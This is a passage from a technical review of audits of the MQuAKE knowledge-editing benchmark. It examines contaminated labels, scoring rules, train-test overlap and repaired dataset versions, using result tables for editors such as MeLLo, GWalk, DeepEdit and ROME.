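On CF-3K, the repairs raise GWalk's score by 21 points but barely raise MeLLo's. Even on the repaired set, MeLLo correctly answers only 8% of the edited cases and 18% of the unedited ones, so most of the corrected labels belong to questions it gets wrong anyway.

MQuAKE-T doesn't fit this pattern, because MeLLo gains more than GWalk there. Corrected labels can't explain this, since contamination affects only one case when all are edited. But the auditors also had Llama-3.1-405B rewrite every question. MeLLo gets about 250 more cases right, which exceeds the 233 they had flagged for missing information, so the new wording probably made other questions easier too.

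Differences between runs can be larger than the effect of the repair. Zhong and colleagues reported 51.3% for MeLLo on MQuAKE-T, 20 points above the auditors' result on the same unrepaired dataset, but they used an earlier version of Vicuna-7B than the auditors did.

In a comparison independent of GWalk, Wang and colleagues deleted the 998 contaminated cases from CF-3K, called the rest MQuAKE-2002, and scored the same editors on both sets. Their own editor, DeepEdit, reasons step by step and uses stored edits instead of the model's own knowledge when both pass its checks. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how often each editor's answer matched the label on the deleted cases.

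| Model and editor, all cases edited | CF-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | Deleted cases (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEMIT | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MeLLo | 10.8% | 11.8% | 9% |
| text-davinci-003, MeLLo | 25.6% | 27.8% | 21% |
| text-davinci-003, DeepEdit | 38.8% | 54.8% | 7% |

With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, DeepEdit is about twice as accurate as MeLLo on the clean cases but matches only a third as many labels on the contaminated ones. Wrong labels should have this effect, because an editor matches a wrong label by missing another case's edit. The estimates are rough, since MQuAKE-2002 also leaves fewer edits in the memory, which makes the right one easier to find.

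### The cost of each error

The auditors also fixed one kind of error at a time and ran GWalk on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each fix. All the scores are for CF-3K.

| Error fixed | 100 edited: edited | 100 edited: unedited | 1,000 edited: edited | 1,000 edited: unedited | 3,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 45.7% | 41.3% | 43.5% | 39.57% |
| Edited-to-edited contamination | 70.0% | 46.0% | 73.9% | 43.0% | 71.36% |
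| Edited-to-unedited contamination | 37.0% | 72.4% | 40.9% | 72.2% | 39.87% |
| Missing information | 41.0% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| All | 69.0% | 77.1% | 74.6% | 75.3% | 71.53% |

Each contamination fix raises scores on the cases it targets and barely changes scores on the other group. Rewriting the questions adds 3 to 6 points everywhere.

However, the gains from fixing edited-to-edited contamination are too large for corrected labels alone to explain. With 3,000 cases edited, the score rises by 31.8 points, or about 954 cases. For the labels to account for that, GWalk would have to answer 96% of the 998 corrected cases correctly, although it had answered at most 59% of the other 2,002. With 100 cases edited, the fix adds 32 points, although the auditors counted only 14 contaminated cases. Something besides the labels must have changed between the runs, and the paper doesn't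 explain what. The evidence that fixing the contamination raises scores is convincing, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The table also shows that the original labels measure performance poorly when a test includes unedited cases. With the contamination fixed, the model answers about 72% of the unedited cases correctly. An editor with an empty memory should do about as well on these cases under the original labels, which list the answers that hold without any edits. It would fail nearly all the edited cases, so its total would be about 70% with 100 cases edited and 48% with 1,000. Both totals would be higher than GWalk's on the unrepaired data, which are 45.5% and 42.7%.

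After the repair, GWalk's total score with 1,000 cases edited is 75%, compared with about 50% for the empty memory. With 100 cases edited, their scores are still only about 2 points apart, because 2,900 of the 3,000 questions concern unedited cases. The total score is therefore a poor measure of editing when few cases are edited, even if every label is correct.

### Three questions, one correct answer needed

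Under the any-of-three rule of Zhong and colleagues, a model with an independent probability *p* of answering each question correctly passes a case with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)³

If success on each of the three wordings were independent, a model that answers 30% of questions correctly would get at least one wording right, and so pass, in 66% of cases. A model that answers 70% correctly would pass 97%. The real inflation is smaller because a model that gets one wording right usually gets the others right too, and there would be no inflation if it always got all three right or all three wrong.

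Wang and colleagues scored only the first question of each case, which gives an idea of the size of the effect on scores. Both groups tested MeLLo with text-davinci-003 on CF-3K.

| Cases edited together | First question only | Any of three | Any of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.2% | 50.5% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 25.6% | 41.2% | 59% |

Scores are 16 to 18 points higher under the more lenient rule, about half the difference expected under independence. Some of the difference may come from how each group ran the editor, as the two results for MeLLo on MQuAKE-T suggest.

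The rule protects a model from failing because of one defective question, but that protection matters less in the repaired data, where the auditors rewrote every question. A user who asks once gets one answer, so the average over the three questions would better estimate how often that answer is right.

### What edited-only tests miss

The auditors measured what a test of edited cases alone can hide by scoring edited and unedited cases separately on the repaired MQuAKE-T. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

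| Editor | 100 edited: edited | 100 edited: unedited | 500 edited: edited | 500 edited: unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 59.0% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 7.9% |
| GWalk | 47.0% | 45.7% | 51.2% | 45.2% |

On edited cases alone, MeLLo ranks first with 100 edits and almost level with GWalk with 500. But under MeLLo, the model fails more than 90% of the unedited cases, including many that it can answer under GWalk. MeLLo fetches an edit for every subquestion, which does a lot of harm in unedited cases because they need no edits. It does little harm in edited cases, where an edit is usually needed.

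MQuAKE-Hard, a second dataset by Wang and colleagues, goes further. All four facts in each of its 429 cases are edited, so an editor is always right to prefer its memory. With text-davinci-003 and all cases edited, DeepEdit scores 49.2% on MQuAKE-Hard, compared with 38.8% on CF-3K. MeLLo falls from 25.6% on CF-3K to 2.3%, so having every fact in memory isn't enough by itself for a high score.

Wang and colleagues did check whether DeepEdit harms unedited answers. They asked each CF-3K question with only other cases' edits in the memory, and counted the original answer as correct. GPT-3.5 scored 55.7% without an editor and 55.5% with DeepEdit, and they present this as evidence of robustness. But if they used all the other cases' edits, those edits changed the correct answer to most of the questions, so a working editor should have scored much lower. The result supports their conclusion only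 if they first removed the edits that change the answer, and they don't say whether they did.

### Training data, shared sources and shortcuts

*PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a retrieval editor of the same name with components that need training. According to the auditors, the editor was trained on the 6,218 cases of the full MQuAKE-CF that are not in CF-3K, and tested on CF-3K. The training and test sets use the same 37 relations and many of the same facts.

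The auditors scored the editor separately on cases from each part, using a set of 6,334 cases without contamination between edited cases. These are the results with Vicuna-7B v1.5 and all cases edited:

| Editor | Training cases | Test cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 7.72% | 4.58% | 6.83% |
| PokeMQA | 30.82% | 3.25% | 21.77% |
| GWalk | 62.11% | 44.64% | 56.62% |

MeLLo and GWalk have no trained components but also score lower on the test cases, so those cases must be harder, probably because CF-3K has a larger share of long chains. The added difficulty can't account for PokeMQA's drop to about a tenth of its training score. PokeMQA scores far above MeLLo on all cases combined, but only because it trained on about two-thirds of them. On the test cases alone, it scores slightly below MeLLo.

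This is good evidence that PokeMQA does much better on the cases it trained on, but it doesn't prove that the published scores were inflated, because those came from the CF-3K cases. A score of 3.25% on such cases doesn't suggest that familiarity with the 37 relations helped much.

Two other editors, RAE and GLAME, look up unedited facts in Wikidata, which is also the source of MQuAKE's chains. A chain that a language model might not recall may therefore be fully present in the editor's database, under the same relation names. The auditors say this may be an advantage but have not confirmed it. It could be tested by swapping in a different knowledge base or by using questions whose facts are missing from Wikidata.

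GWalk isn't neutral either. It doesn't use Wikidata or train on the benchmark, but it requires every edit to fit into a triple and every question to break down into a chain of relations, which is how MQuAKE's designers built the cases. The auditors acknowledge that almost all multi-hop editors share this limitation.

A model can also reach the right final answer through a wrong intermediate one. Asked for the continent of the country where Kamal Haasan is a citizen, it might name Japan as the country and still answer "Asia". *PokeMQA* proposes a stricter measure, Hop-Acc, which counts a case as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. Hop-Acc requires an editor that writes out its steps in a fixed format, so it doesn't suit a model that answers directly.

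A model can also take a wrong route by using a factual shortcut, linking the first subject directly to the final answer because the two often appear together in its training text. Shortcuts raise scores before an edit but should lower them after an edit to a fact in the middle of the chain, because they still lead to the old answer. A 2024 paper by Ju and colleagues investigates these shortcuts. The auditors list it as using CF-3K with all cases edited, the setting in which contamination affects a third of the labels.

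### Updates that a model already knows

A model trained on recent text may already output the updated real-world facts in MQuAKE-T, in which case an edit that does nothing would seem to succeed. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B out of their main comparison on MQuAKE-T for this reason, although they later used it to test MeLLo on the same dataset.

Unedited cases keep their 2021 answers as labels, so a model that gives the updated answer is marked wrong. In the audit, with one case edited, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under GWalk gives the 2021 answer in 74.7% of the unedited cases, so it can have given the updated answer instead in at most 25.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the 2021 answer in 44.2%, which raises the limit to 55.8%.

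Both models date from 2024. Newer models probably know more of the changes in MQuAKE-T, and they may also know about later changes. An unedited model that has learned that Keir Starmer followed Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister would match neither the old answer nor the new one. Researchers can measure prior knowledge by scoring the unedited model against the new answers, and should report that score with any result on MQuAKE-T.

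### What each repair leaves unfixed

The four repairs make different sacrifices. The table follows the counts by the auditors.

| Repair | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-2002 | Removes the 998 contaminated cases | The other four kinds of error |
| CF-3K-v2 | Replaces the 3,000-case subset | Contamination of unedited cases, 633 cases with missing information, 17 duplicates |
| Remastered, with masking | Rewrites the questions and hides clashing edits from each question | No use for editors that change weights |
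| CF-6334 | Keeps 6,334 cases that don't contaminate one another when edited | Few long chains that mix edited and unedited facts |

Deleting cases changes the benchmark's difficulty as well as its labels. The average chain in MQuAKE-2002 has 2.7 facts, compared with 3.0 in CF-3K. This difference in difficulty matters most when few cases are edited together. In batches of 100, contamination should affect only about 14% of the edited cases, yet DeepEdit's score with GPT-3.5 rises from 47.2% on CF-3K to 60.1% on MQuAKE-2002. Correct labels alone should raise it to about 55%, so easier questions probably account for some of the gain.

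CF-3K-v2 has as many cases as the original, but 1,135 are two-hop, 1,136 three-hop and 729 four-hop, where the original had 1,000 of each. Apart from its incomplete questions, it is suitable for testing edited cases. It is unsuitable for testing unedited ones, because editing 1,000 cases still contaminates 1,591 of the other 2,000. This contamination is why GWalk scores only 41% on CF-3K-v2, compared with 57% on the masked version.

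#### Why masking can't serve weight editors

Masking keeps every case in the dataset and adjusts the memory for each question. If another case edits a fact in the question's chain that should stay unedited, a program hides that edit while the model answers. For the question about Housemarque's headquarters, it would hide the edit that makes Black Speech the language of Helsinki. It would restore that edit for the question about Matti Vanhanen's workplace, which depends on it. No chain has more than four facts, so the program hides at most four of the full dataset's 7,252 edits at a time.

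A retrieval editor can mask edits for each question because it stores them as separate entries in a list. An editor such as MEMIT writes all the edits into one set of weights, which is then used to answer every question. To imitate masking, a researcher would have to produce a separate edited model for each set of hidden edits, possibly thousands of models.

Masking also makes the test easier, because the editor is never tested on a question whose answer another case's edit has changed. Multi-hop tests are meant to measure whether an editor follows such consequences. One could instead apply all the edits and recompute the labels. Case 1968 would get the label Tolkien, and the question about Haasan's continent would get North America. This would give one consistent set of facts that suits every kind of editor, but only where the knowledge base contains the facts needed to complete the new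 chain.

#### The set for weight editors

CF-6334 gives weight editors a fixed set of edits, but as a side effect its selection favors cases whose facts are all edited. Other cases can't contaminate these, and CF-6334 keeps all 3,668 of them from the repaired full dataset. It keeps fewer than half of the partly edited cases, and only 142 of the 1,355 with four hops. These cases require the model to combine a new fact with several it already knows.

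It is also a poor test of unedited questions when every case is edited. The auditors report an "unedited" score for that setting, but their percentages are consistent with a group of only 63 cases. PokeMQA's scores of 1.59% with Vicuna and 69.84% with Mistral would be 1 and 44 correct answers out of 63.

### Weight editors still fail

Editors that change weights still score poorly when the labels are correct. In the audit's tests on CF-6334, which used three models and edited between 100 and 6,334 cases, ROME scores less than 1% and MEND between 7% and 13%. GWalk scores between 54% and 74% in the same tests. ROME also fails on unedited questions, so the many edits have probably damaged the model. ROME was designed to insert one fact at a time, so this is a harsh test of it.

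Zhong and colleagues edited each case separately in their original experiments, which avoids this problem. After ROME edits on MQuAKE-T, GPT-J recalled every edited fact, and it recalled all the single facts in 97.7% of the chains. Yet its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% before editing to 0.3%. When the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 11.3%. Missing information affects about 12% of MQuAKE-T's cases, too few to explain these losses. The finding that a model can recall an edited fact without using it in a chain therefore still holds after the audit.

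### Versions in later papers

A result "on MQuAKE" can come from any of these datasets, and papers use them differently. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses CF-3K and edits one case at a time in its main experiments, so contamination can't occur there. Its appendix reports tests that edit up to 3,000 cases together, where the version of the dataset matters a great deal.

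*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on GPT-J with a curated subset of two-hop questions. The edited fact comes first in the chain in 240 cases and second in 359. The paper scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question separately, so readers can tell whether a model that fails the full question lacked one of the facts or had both and didn't combine them. They couldn't tell this from a single multi-hop score.
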